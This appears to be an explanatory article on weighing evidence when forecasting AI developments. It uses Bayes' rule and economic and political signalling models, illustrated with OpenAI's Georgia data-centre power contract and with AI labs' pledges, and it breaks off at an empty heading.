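# Weighing verifiable commitments against cheap signals when forecasting AI developments

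## What does it mean to weigh evidence in a forecast about AI?

Forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event and revising it as news comes in. News about artificial intelligence (AI) includes chief executives' predictions, safety pledges, signed power contracts, job adverts and stories from unnamed sources. Some of these cost the sender nothing and can't be checked, while others cost billions of dollars or leave traces that any outsider can inspect. Weighing this evidence means deciding how far each item should raise or lower the probability, and the standard tool for doing so is Bayes' rule, from probability theory.

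Two documents about one lab (a company that develops frontier AI models) show the difference between a promise and a signed contract. On 22 July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced Project Camellia, a data-centre campus in Effingham County, Georgia. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) said the company was "contracting" with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, and that significant work remained on design, financing and the operating model. On 27 August, Georgia Power sent its regulator a letter, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026), with a "fully executed" agreement for 3,210 megawatts, whose size and dates match the OpenAI deal. The letter proves that the agreement was signed, but not that OpenAI has paid anything yet.

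CNA's *Southern Co unit signs 25-year power deal with OpenAI* treated the deal as signed on the day it was announced in July. But Peter Hubbard, one of the five members of the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, described the document the utility had submitted a week before the announcement as a 100-page unsigned contract, according to The Current GA's *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract* (2026). The contract would have no effective date until both parties signed. A forecaster who relied on the CNA headline would have counted a contract that was not yet in force.

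How far should each item move a forecast that OpenAI will build the campus?

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. Odds express the same judgement as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 30% is equivalent to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

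Before the news arrives, the forecaster needs a starting probability, called the prior. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. They have to judge which class to use. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere gives the example of someone considering founding a startup. That person could look up the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, or of startups founded by friends, and might find a different rate for each. For the Georgia campus, the class could be all announced company data centres, only those above a gigawatt, or only OpenAI's own, which are too few to give a reliable rate.

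The news then enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule in odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where "posterior" means after the evidence. The derivation takes two lines. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The ordinary form of the rule is P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula holds with "not H" in place of H. Divide the first by the second and P(E) cancels, which leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

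Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 80% of firms that will build a campus would make an announcement like the one of 22 July, and that 60% of firms that will not build one would also make it, because they hope to attract lenders or please investors. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. A prior of 30% is odds of 0.43. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 0.57, a probability of about 36%.

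Counting firms gives the same answer. Out of 100 firms, 30 will build, and 24 of those announce. The other 70 will not build, but 42 of them also announce. So 24 of the 66 announcers build, which is 36%. The announcement is weak evidence because 60% of the firms that will not build also make one, compared with 80% of those that will. Someone who looked only at the 80% could mistake it for strong evidence.

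The lack of an announcement is also evidence. On the same numbers, 20% of builders and 40% of non-builders announce nothing, a ratio of 0.5, so silence lowers the 30% to about 18%. This holds only if builders tend to announce early. *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that local officials in Effingham County kept the OpenAI project secret for months before July. Silence in the spring of 2026 was therefore weak evidence that nothing was coming.

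Suppose 60% of firms that will build have an executed contract at this stage, compared with 10% of firms that will not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises a 30% prior to 72%. These figures are invented, like the others, and finding defensible ones is a separate task. A forecaster who has already moved to 36% because of the announcement has to estimate the contract's ratio from firms that have announced, to avoid counting the same information twice.

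### Capability, intention and execution

A likelihood ratio depends on both the evidence and the hypothesis. People who ask whether a piece of AI news is "significant" usually overlook this. Questions about AI fall into three kinds, and the same document can be decisive for one kind and nearly uninformative for another.

Questions of capability are about what AI systems will be able to do, questions of intention are about what a company or state means to do, and questions of execution are about whether someone will carry out a stated plan.

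The Georgia contract is strong evidence of intention. A lab with no plan to use the power would have little reason to sign for 25 years of it, so the ratio is probably well above 6. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has published a policy brief on how governments can reveal and assess intentions in AI. It includes a warning that private companies lead much of the innovation and that their motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. OpenAI's signature is therefore poor evidence of what the US government wants.

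The same contract is weaker evidence that the campus will be finished, because sincere plans can fail. In November 2026 the county approved a preliminary site plan, the second of three reviews, and site preparation was under way for construction to begin in early 2027. By then opponents had filed three lawsuits, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Suppose the contract makes a forecaster 95% sure that OpenAI means to build, and that three in four sincere plans of this kind are completed. The chance of a finished campus is then about 71%, and more proof of sincerity could raise it to 75% at most. Raising it further would take evidence about the obstacles, such as a court ruling, a financing agreement or the outcome of the county's final review.

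For capability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because OpenAI would sign for 3.2 gigawatts whether or not that much computing produces far more capable systems, so long as the company believed it would. Signing is therefore evidence of OpenAI's belief, and it is evidence about capability only to the extent that OpenAI knows something outsiders do not.

Each kind of question also needs an exact wording before any ratio makes sense. "Will OpenAI build the Georgia campus?" could mean one building with power in 2028 or the full 3.2 gigawatts in 2032. OpenAI went from four buildings in its first plan to six in the one the county approved, without adding floor space, so a question about "all four buildings" would have become unanswerable within months. Capability questions are even harder to word exactly. Sempere reports that a colleague, Misha Yagudin, knew of at least five ways to make "human-level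 AGI" (artificial general intelligence) precise enough to forecast.

Sempere's deeper objection is that Bayes' rule only shifts belief among the hypotheses a forecaster has listed, so it can't help with one that nobody has thought of. He suspects that the true hypothesis is often missing in forecasts of AI progress, and points to the many observers who failed to predict the rise of large language models. The objection is strongest for forecasts of capability. But Bayes' rule is reliable for questions such as whether a campus in Georgia will have power by a given date, because anyone can list the possible answers in advance.

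### Four properties of a signal

A signal is any act or message that others use to draw conclusions about the sender. When people call one signal "stronger" or "more credible" than another, they may have any of four properties in mind.

*Cost to the sender* is what the sender gives up by sending the signal, whether or not it is true. The *extra cost if false* is how much more the signal costs a bluffer than an honest sender. *Checkability* is whether outsiders can verify the claim themselves. *Difficulty of reversal* is how hard it would be for the sender to back out later.

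| | Cost to the sender | Extra cost if false | Checkable by outsiders | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost none | Some reputation, later | The words, but not the intention | Very low |
| Pledge | Almost none at first | Reputation, if someone keeps count | Later, if the wording is specific | Low |
| Letter of intent | Staff and lawyers' time | Small, usually no penalty | The signatures, if the parties publish them | Low |
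| Contract | Fees, collateral, minimum payments | The exit penalty | Its existence often, its terms often not | As high as the exit terms |
| Purchase | The price | The price less the resale value | Partly, through accounts and deliveries | Medium |
| Finished building | Very large, and already sunk | No bluff about construction is left to make | Yes | High, though another tenant may move in |

The usual terms correspond to these columns. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked when it is made, so it scores low on all four. A costly signal costs a bluffer more than an honest sender, which places it in the second column rather than the first. Economists' models of signalling depend on this difference in cost. Verifiable evidence belongs to the third column. A binding commitment is a promise whose breach carries a penalty that someone else can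 enforce, so it scores high on the second and fourth. A letter of intent looks like a binding commitment because it is signed, but it only states a plan to make a deal and usually obliges neither side to complete it.

The first two properties are the easiest to mix up, because large sums are impressive. OpenAI promised Effingham County $80 million in community benefits "over the life of the project". That is a lot of money for a lab that builds the campus, but a lab that dropped the project in its first year would presumably pay little of it. The promise therefore costs a bluffing lab less than one that intends to build, and the $80 million adds almost nothing to the announcement as evidence that the campus will be built.

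Another weakness of pledges is their limited scope. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). That wording seems to exclude campuses that OpenAI leases from a developer.

Contracts vary most, so knowing that a company has signed one tells a forecaster little. Under the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations*, from April 2025, a customer of 100 megawatts or more pays the normal rate or a minimum bill, whichever is higher, and one that leaves early owes the minimum bill for every remaining period of the contract. That exit penalty is heavy on paper, but Hubbard told a forum in June 2026 that loopholes allow a company to make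 only four years of payments instead of a full 15. Outsiders cannot check what OpenAI would owe, because the public version of its contract is completely redacted, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). A forecaster can therefore confirm that the contract exists but not what it would cost to leave, which is the information that would distinguish a company that intends to build from one that is bluffing.

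Georgia Power promised not to recover any shortfall from other customers if OpenAI or another data-centre operator ended its contract early. It did so to win over the regulator's staff, who had been preparing to object. The utility signed even though it would lose money if the exit payments were too small, which is some indirect evidence that OpenAI will stay or pay, since a second party has put its own money at risk on that outcome. The evidence is only as good as the promise, which would take three votes on the commission to enforce. Commenting on an earlier form of the promise in The Current GA's *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* (2026), Hubbard said that "you need both the guarantee and the enforceability of the guarantee".

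Someone other than the company that makes a promise can also bear the losses if it is broken. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* cites unnamed people familiar with the deal, who said that if OpenAI left, the developer would look for another tenant at the same price, then try to sell. The chip maker Nvidia would cover the loss in value, up to $105 billion once the first phase is complete, according to the same people. The headline size of a deal is therefore a bad guide to what the tenant would lose by leaving.

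Purchases and finished buildings are harder to fake, but they prove less than they seem to. A lab can resell chips or install them elsewhere, so buying them is better evidence of its demand for computing than of its plans for any one site. OpenAI says its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is already operating at scale. That settles whether it could carry out its plans there, but adds only one favourable case to the base rate for judging whether it will do so in Georgia.

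### How forecasts are scored

One outcome is not enough to judge a forecast of 36%, so forecasters keep score over many questions. The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave the campus a 36% chance of opening would score (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41 if it opened and (0.36 − 0)² = 0.13 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

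The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the true probability. If the true chance is q and the forecaster answers p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggeration and false modesty both worsen the score on average. Sempere notes that, as a side effect, scoring rules often reward forecasters for keeping information from one another.

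A raw Brier score means little without the base rate. Sempere cites a score of 0.07 for experts who forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead, and thinks it "isn't terrible". That may be right, but if an event happens in 5% of cases, a person who says 5% every time scores just under 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular case.

Being calibrated is different from weighing evidence well. A forecaster is calibrated if events she puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster who gives every project the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help tell one project from another. Checking calibration still helps test likelihood ratios. If a forecaster goes from 30% to 36% whenever a project is announced, and only one in five of those projects gets built, then either her prior or her likelihood ratio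 was too high.

That test is slow for AI. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, forecasters who say 2% have a worse record than those who say zero. Large campuses are more common, but they take years to finish. Anyone who raised their forecast for Effingham County from 30% to 72% in August 2026 may have to wait until 2032, when the last phase of power is due, and will then have only one result to learn from.

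## Why can a costly or checkable act say more than a statement?

Anyone can make the same statement at no cost, so a forecaster learns most from acts that a bluffer would find expensive or impossible to copy. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out when such acts are informative, and political scientists later extended their work to threats and promises between states.

### Spence's signalling model

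In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could tell more productive applicants from less productive ones. He assumed that education makes nobody more productive but is easier for productive people to acquire. In his numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 unit and the other produces 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Employers pay 2 to applicants who have at least a required amount R and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If R is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will qualify, because meeting the requirement costs them less than 1 and costs the others more than 1.

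The general condition is

cost to a serious sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a bluffer

Suppose a lab tells customers that its next model will be ready by December, and guarantees to pay them $100 million if it is late. Suppose also that a lab on schedule has a 10% chance of being late and a bluffing lab has a 90% chance. The guarantee would cost the first lab $10 million on average and the second $90 million. If the customers' trust is worth $40 million to either lab, only the lab on schedule will offer the guarantee, and it will pay nothing if it delivers on time. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes the same point about signals between states, which must be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender but not necessarily for the honest one.

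With these figures, only one of the two labs would offer a guarantee between about $44 million and $400 million. Both would offer a smaller one, and neither would offer a larger one. A guarantee of $300 million is therefore no better as evidence than one of $50 million. LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) make this point more generally: when the signal costs productive people less, there are infinitely many equilibria in which it perfectly reveals who is productive. The expense may even be a waste for society, since the information can be worth less than the cost of conveying it, as Autor explains in his MIT lecture notes on Spence's model. But a forecaster who did not pay for the signal can still use it.

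In practice, some bluffers send the signal too. If every serious sender and a share q of bluffers send it, the likelihood ratio is 1/q. If q is 0.25, the ratio is 4, which raises a 30% prior to 63%. If q is 1, the ratio is 1, and the signal is worthless as evidence however hard it was to send. If only a share s of serious senders send it, the ratio falls to s/q.

A lab that is behind schedule may still offer the guarantee. If it is about to run out of money, it may value trust at far more than $40 million. It may also sincerely believe that it is on schedule, in which case the guarantee won't deter it, because it expects to pay only $10 million. Costs are therefore better at deterring lies than sincere mistakes. As with the Georgia campus, even perfect proof that a lab is sincere would support at most a 90% chance of delivery by December.

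The share q can also rise over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about how AI developers can show good intentions, lists as an open question how a signal's meaning shifts in response to perverse incentives. Once investors start to reward a signal, more bluffers will find it worth sending. A ratio a forecaster estimated from old cases may then be too high for new ones.

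### When free statements inform

Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check, can sometimes be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a sender can convey this way. The sender knows the true state θ, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which could stand for how close a model is to completion. The receiver hears the message and chooses an estimate a. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)² and the sender's is (a − θ − b)², so the sender wants the estimate to exceed θ by b, which measures the conflict of interest.

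Exact reports cannot survive this conflict. If the receiver took every number at face value, the sender would add b. The receiver would learn to subtract it, and the sender would then add more. What can survive is a vaguer language, in which the sender only indicates the range where θ lies. A sender whose θ falls exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, and with quadratic losses this makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, a message can carry N distinct meanings only if

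2N(N−1)b < 1

If b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three meanings and 1.2 for four. It must be less than 1, so the sender can convey at most three meanings, which cover the ranges from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. If b = 0.3, the left side is already 1.2 for two meanings, so the sender can convey nothing and a sensible receiver ignores every message. The formula gives an upper limit on what free messages can convey, because a receiver who expects nonsense will ignore them even when b is small.

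The ranges are unequal, which is useful to forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% prior to the hypothesis that θ is above 0.8. With b = 0.05, the sender is certain to report the top range if the hypothesis is true and has a 42% chance of reporting it if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.4, and the report raises the forecast to 37.5%. A report of the lowest range would rule the hypothesis out and place θ within a band only 0.13 wide. When a sender is known to exaggerate, bad news is more precise than good news, so a lab's admission that a model is behind schedule deserves more weight than its claim that the model is nearly finished.

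The conflict of interest, b, depends on the audience as well as the speaker. A lab has little reason to mislead the engineers installing its cooling about how much heat its chips give off, because both sides want the cooling to work. When it tells investors how soon its next model will arrive, it gains from sounding optimistic, at least until the date passes. Cheap signals are informative when the speaker and audience have similar interests, so a forecaster should ask who a statement was meant for and what the speaker wanted from them.

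### What silence means when claims can be checked

Verifiable evidence, unlike a costly signal, can be strong regardless of expense. A satellite image of a finished data hall is strong evidence that a lab has one, because a lab without a hall would have nothing to photograph. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* uses the term "fakeability" for how difficult it is to send a signal without performing the associated act. The likelihood ratio for verifiable evidence depends on how often false claims pass the check. If every true claim passes and 1% of false ones do, the ratio is 100.

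When a sender could prove a claim, staying silent is evidence too. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that silence can lead a sceptical audience to assume the worst. Suppose five labs have run the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but cannot lie. If all five kept quiet, customers would assume the average of 60, so the labs with 80 and 100 would do better to publish. Customers would then assume an average of 40 for the three silent labs, so the lab with 60 would publish. The average for the last two would then be 30, so the lab with 40 would publish as well. Only the lab that scored 20 would have nothing to gain from publishing, and customers could work out its score from its silence.

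This reasoning holds only if publishing is free and the audience knows that the lab has a result, knows which results the lab would want to show, and notices when a result is missing. Customers who have never heard of the test will not notice.

The condition that publishing is free fails when publishing reveals trade secrets. If the information competitors gain hurts a lab as much as losing 25 points, the labs with 100 and 80 still publish, but the process stops there. The lab with 60 stays silent because publishing would leave it with 35, while customers assume an average of 40 for the silent labs. Customers then can't distinguish its decent result from the two poor ones.

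A lab's silence is weaker evidence of a poor model when the lab may have no result to publish. Suppose all labs with poor models stay silent, and labs with good models publish if they have run the test. If half of the labs with good models have not run it, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 in favour of a poor model. If 90% of them have not, the ratio is only about 1.1.

The redacted exit terms in OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power show why the conditions matter. If utilities redact strict and lenient contracts alike to protect their bargaining position, the redaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that the terms are weak. It would be stronger evidence if utilities with strict exit penalties usually disclosed them so that their regulators' critics could see them.

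### Tied hands, sunk costs and two later additions

Spence's students pay before they apply for a job, while the lab with the delivery guarantee pays only if it fails to deliver. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applies this difference to governments that want others to believe their threats. A leader can sink costs by spending money immediately, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish the leader for not following through.

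In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which would put q at zero. That result depends on treating the two kinds as separate. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation combines them, because the state pays for it whatever happens and it also improves the state's odds of winning a war. In his model, leaders can bluff in equilibrium, so even an expensive mobilisation does not prove resolve.

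Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's distinction rests on two separate questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Combining the possible answers gives four mechanisms, and Quek named the two new ones instalment costs and reducible costs. CSET's policy brief on AI intentions uses the same four and gives examples of each.

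| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does following through lower the bill? | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | Unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
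| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, partly or fully | Investments in more interpretable models, commitments to help develop AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

Most real signals combine several of these types of cost. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, the construction bill is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. CSET's examples also combine them. A testing facility is a sunk cost if it stands empty, but if the lab keeps its promise to test its models, it recovers some of the money by using the facility, so part of the cost is reducible.

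Readers of AI news can easily mistake an announced cost for a sunk one. Quek notes that when a government announces a base, the sunk cost begins only with construction. Similarly, a lab that announces it will spend $50 billion next year is promising future instalments, which it may stop paying. Quek argues that instalments the sender could abandon may need a tied-hands mechanism behind them. The exit penalty in a power contract is one such mechanism.

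A reducible cost can be persuasive even when it is small. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of US personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which would have reduced American losses in a war without changing who won it. Soviet military intelligence also reported that US hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, received the report just before proposing a peaceful settlement. The report was one of three pieces of intelligence that Quek lists, so its separate effect is unknown. Preparing hospitals costs little compared with fighting, but a government that did not expect to fight would have little reason to do it, unless it wanted Soviet spies to notice.

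CSET's brief also applies the mechanisms to companies. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the brief treats this as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid a rush. The delay may well have been expensive, but a lab whose product was not ready would also have waited. If outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, the delay is only modest evidence of restraint. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

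### When a public statement ties a lab's hands

Unilateral policy statements are the most questionable entry in CSET's list, since many are cheap talk. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down, so a policy statement qualifies only if someone will penalize the sender for doing so.

A promise binds the speaker only if it is specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach, someone is watching who is able and willing to punish one, and the expected punishment exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose a lab promises to test every model before release, and skipping the tests once would earn it $80 million. If customers would withdraw $200 million of business on learning of a breach, but have only a 25% chance of finding out, the expected cost is $50 million and the promise does not bind. If outside evaluators raise the chance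 of discovery to 60%, the expected cost rises to $120 million, which is enough to make the promise binding.

The evidence that audiences punish broken promises is mixed. Quek cites Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that such costs can make assurances credible. A forecaster should therefore treat a lab's public statement as cheap talk until there is a reason to expect punishment, such as a regulator with enforcement powers or evidence that the lab has suffered for earlier breaches.

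### How people respond to costly signals

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read about Country X, which threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one mechanism and one cost level (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). In the sunk-cost version, X had paid the sum and could not recover it. In the tied-hands version, X would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat. In the instalment version, X would pay over time whatever it did. In the reducible version, X had already paid and would get everything back if it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings.

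| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a small cost did no better than a free threat. The averages were slightly lower, but not statistically significantly so. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. If serious senders would nearly always have paid 10, a payment of 2 is more typical of a sender who is not serious, so its likelihood ratio could fall below 1.

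Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. Quek suggests that people found it reasonable to believe a sender who could recover its money by following through. But the four free threats differed only in wording, and their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a larger gap than any effect of tying hands in the experiment. Reducible costs started from the lowest of these ratings and ended almost level with tied hands, so the wording of the free version may explain part of their steep rise.

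The result for instalment costs is weaker than Quek's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, every mechanism improves credibility when costs are high, but for instalment costs the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Only the difference between the small and large instalments was significant, and only barely (p = 0.040). People may discount future payments or doubt that the sender will make them.

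These ratings measure what an audience believes, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the belief is right. Quek's earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), reports three experiments in which real participants played both sender and receiver. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as Spence's logic predicts. Senders expected this to make receivers give way, but receivers were about equally likely to back down with or without the sunk cost. A threat with no sunk cost still deterred 51% of receivers in an internet sample and 56% in a laboratory sample.

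The signals in those games therefore carried information that the receivers failed to use. The cost was only 2 on the same scale of 10, which fits the later finding that small sunk costs impress nobody. Other researchers have found that sinking costs and tying hands can raise credibility in surveys, including one of an elite sample that responded much like the general public. None of these studies involved AI companies or professional forecasters. Still, they are a reason not to judge a signal's strength by how the press or the stock market reacts, since an audience can ignore an informative act or believe an empty threat.

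### When stakes grow or intentions change

Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider an extreme case in which AI gives the country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to secure its preferred outcomes indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, but fear of it might lead a rival to start a preventive war. Patell and Guest identify two problems for any signal of restraint.

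They call one of them the power shift problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise may outgrow any cost that the sender pays now. In their model, a state is either restrained and gains nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive and gains a great deal. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10 and domination would be worth 100 to the aggressive state. The restrained state would pay up to 10 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive state would pay up to 110, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive state will therefore pay any sunk cost that the restrained one will, so q and the likelihood ratio are both 1, and the payment doesn't help the rival tell which kind of state it faces.

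Spence's condition fails here because being believed is worth more to the bluffer than to the honest sender. The same can happen with the lab's delivery guarantee. If success in AI becomes so valuable that 90% of bluffing labs would risk the penalty, up from 25%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.1, and the guarantee raises a 30% prior only to 32%.

Tied hands can still work in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds 100. Both kinds of state would accept such a penalty to avoid war, so the rival learns nothing about a state's intentions from seeing it accept one. But the rival can still feel safe, because even an aggressive state would then be worse off if it attacked. The ratio is therefore 1 for what the state wants, but much higher for what it will do.

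A penalty that large is hard to arrange. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state with overwhelming power might stop caring about its reputation abroad. Sums that look enormous today could also seem trivial after rapid economic growth. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow and forfeiting them after a breach, though these too may be small compared with the gains. The task is easier outside the extreme case, because a rival that is unsure whether the advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only a modest increase in confidence to hold back from war.

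The power shift problem affects promises of restraint more than promises to act. Yoder argues that a rising state's cooperation under today's constraints may be weak evidence of how it will behave once those constraints are gone, but its signals of willingness to fight become more credible as it grows stronger. If the argument carries over from states to companies, forecasters have less reason to doubt a growing lab's commitment to build a data centre than its commitment to delay a dangerous model.

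The type shift problem is that the sender's intentions may change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest show that if a restrained state has a probability p of becoming aggressive, a rival can be at most 1 − p confident that it will stay restrained, even after a signal that proves it is restrained now.

Suppose half of all states are restrained now, and p, the chance that a restrained state later turns aggressive, is 20%. Aggressive states stay aggressive, and all restrained states and no others send the signal. The signal's likelihood ratio is then infinite for whether a state is restrained today. For whether it will be restrained later, the prior is 40%, since a fifth of the restrained half will turn aggressive. Every state that stays restrained has sent the signal, but so has one in six of those that end up aggressive.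 The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the signal raises the forecast from 40% to 80%.

The rival may still be too worried to hold back. In the model, it refrains from preventive war only if p is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 10 and 100, p must be 10% or less, so a 20% risk leads to war even with perfect proof of present restraint. Patell and Guest argue that continuing diplomacy can help, because each exchange gives new evidence about the current leaders. For the same reason, a forecaster should give less weight to a lab's old pledge after its chief executive or board has changed, unless the new leaders have renewed it at some sacrifice to themselves.

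## How does a forecaster put a number on a piece of evidence?

To calculate a signal's likelihood ratio, a forecaster estimates how likely a sincere actor would be to send it and divides that by how likely a bluffer would be to send it. Knowing only that the signal is hard to fake doesn't tell her whether the ratio is 2 or 20. Records of past cases, where they exist, can help her estimate the two probabilities. She has to use judgement for the rest, but she can test that judgement for consistency.

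### From a news item to a ratio

Suppose a lab tells its customers on 10 November that it will shut down its flagship model in the spring. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that the lab will release a successor by 31 December, and wants to know how much the notice should raise that figure.

The forecaster first writes down her hypothesis, a release by 31 December, and its rival, which is everything else that could happen. She divides the rival into a short delay (60%) and a delay of more than six months (40%). Labs that are a few weeks late might well have sent such a notice already, so she puts the chance at 15%. For labs with a long delay, she puts it at 2.5%. The chance of a notice if the hypothesis is false is the weighted average, 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 10%. She thinks the chance is 40% if the release is on time, so the ratio is 40% / 10% = 4.

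The ratio has to be for the exact evidence, including how she came across it. Suppose she had been watching for ten unrelated signs of a release, each with the same 40% and 10% chances, and only the notice appeared. The chance of at least one sign appearing is 99% if a release is coming and 65% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5. But she also knows that the other nine signs are missing, so the ratio for her full evidence is 4 × (0.6/0.9)⁹ = 0.10, which is strong evidence against a release. If she reported only the notice, its ratio of 4 would wrongly count as evidence for one.

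The forecaster can check her 40% and 10% against past cases. Suppose labs sent a notice early in 8 of 20 seven-week periods that ended in a release, and in 4 of 40 periods without one. These frequencies match her guesses, but the counts are small. Two more notices among the 40 would lower the ratio from 4 to 2.7, and two fewer would raise it to 8.

The forecaster also has to decide which labs to count. Sempere and his colleagues once defined a "leading lab" as one that, within the past two years, had carried out a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest so far. A definition this broad supplies more cases, though some will come from labs that handle releases differently. Sempere also complains that nobody collects data on AI systematically enough, so for many kinds of news a forecaster will find no count.

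The last step is to change the inputs and see what happens to the answer. Starting from 30%, the notice leads to these forecasts.

| Chance of a notice if the release is on time | 5% chance if it is not | 10% chance if it is not | 20% chance if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 56% | 39% |
| 40% | 77% | 63% | 46% |
| 50% | 81% | 68% | 52% |

Moving down a column changes the forecast by about 10 points, and moving along a row changes it by about 30. The forecaster should therefore spend most of her effort estimating how often labs send such notices when no release is near.

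If the forecaster can't choose between 5% and 20%, she should average the two probabilities, which gives 12.5% and a ratio of 3.2. Averaging the two ratios, 8 and 2, would give 5 and overstate the evidence.

### Log-odds and bits

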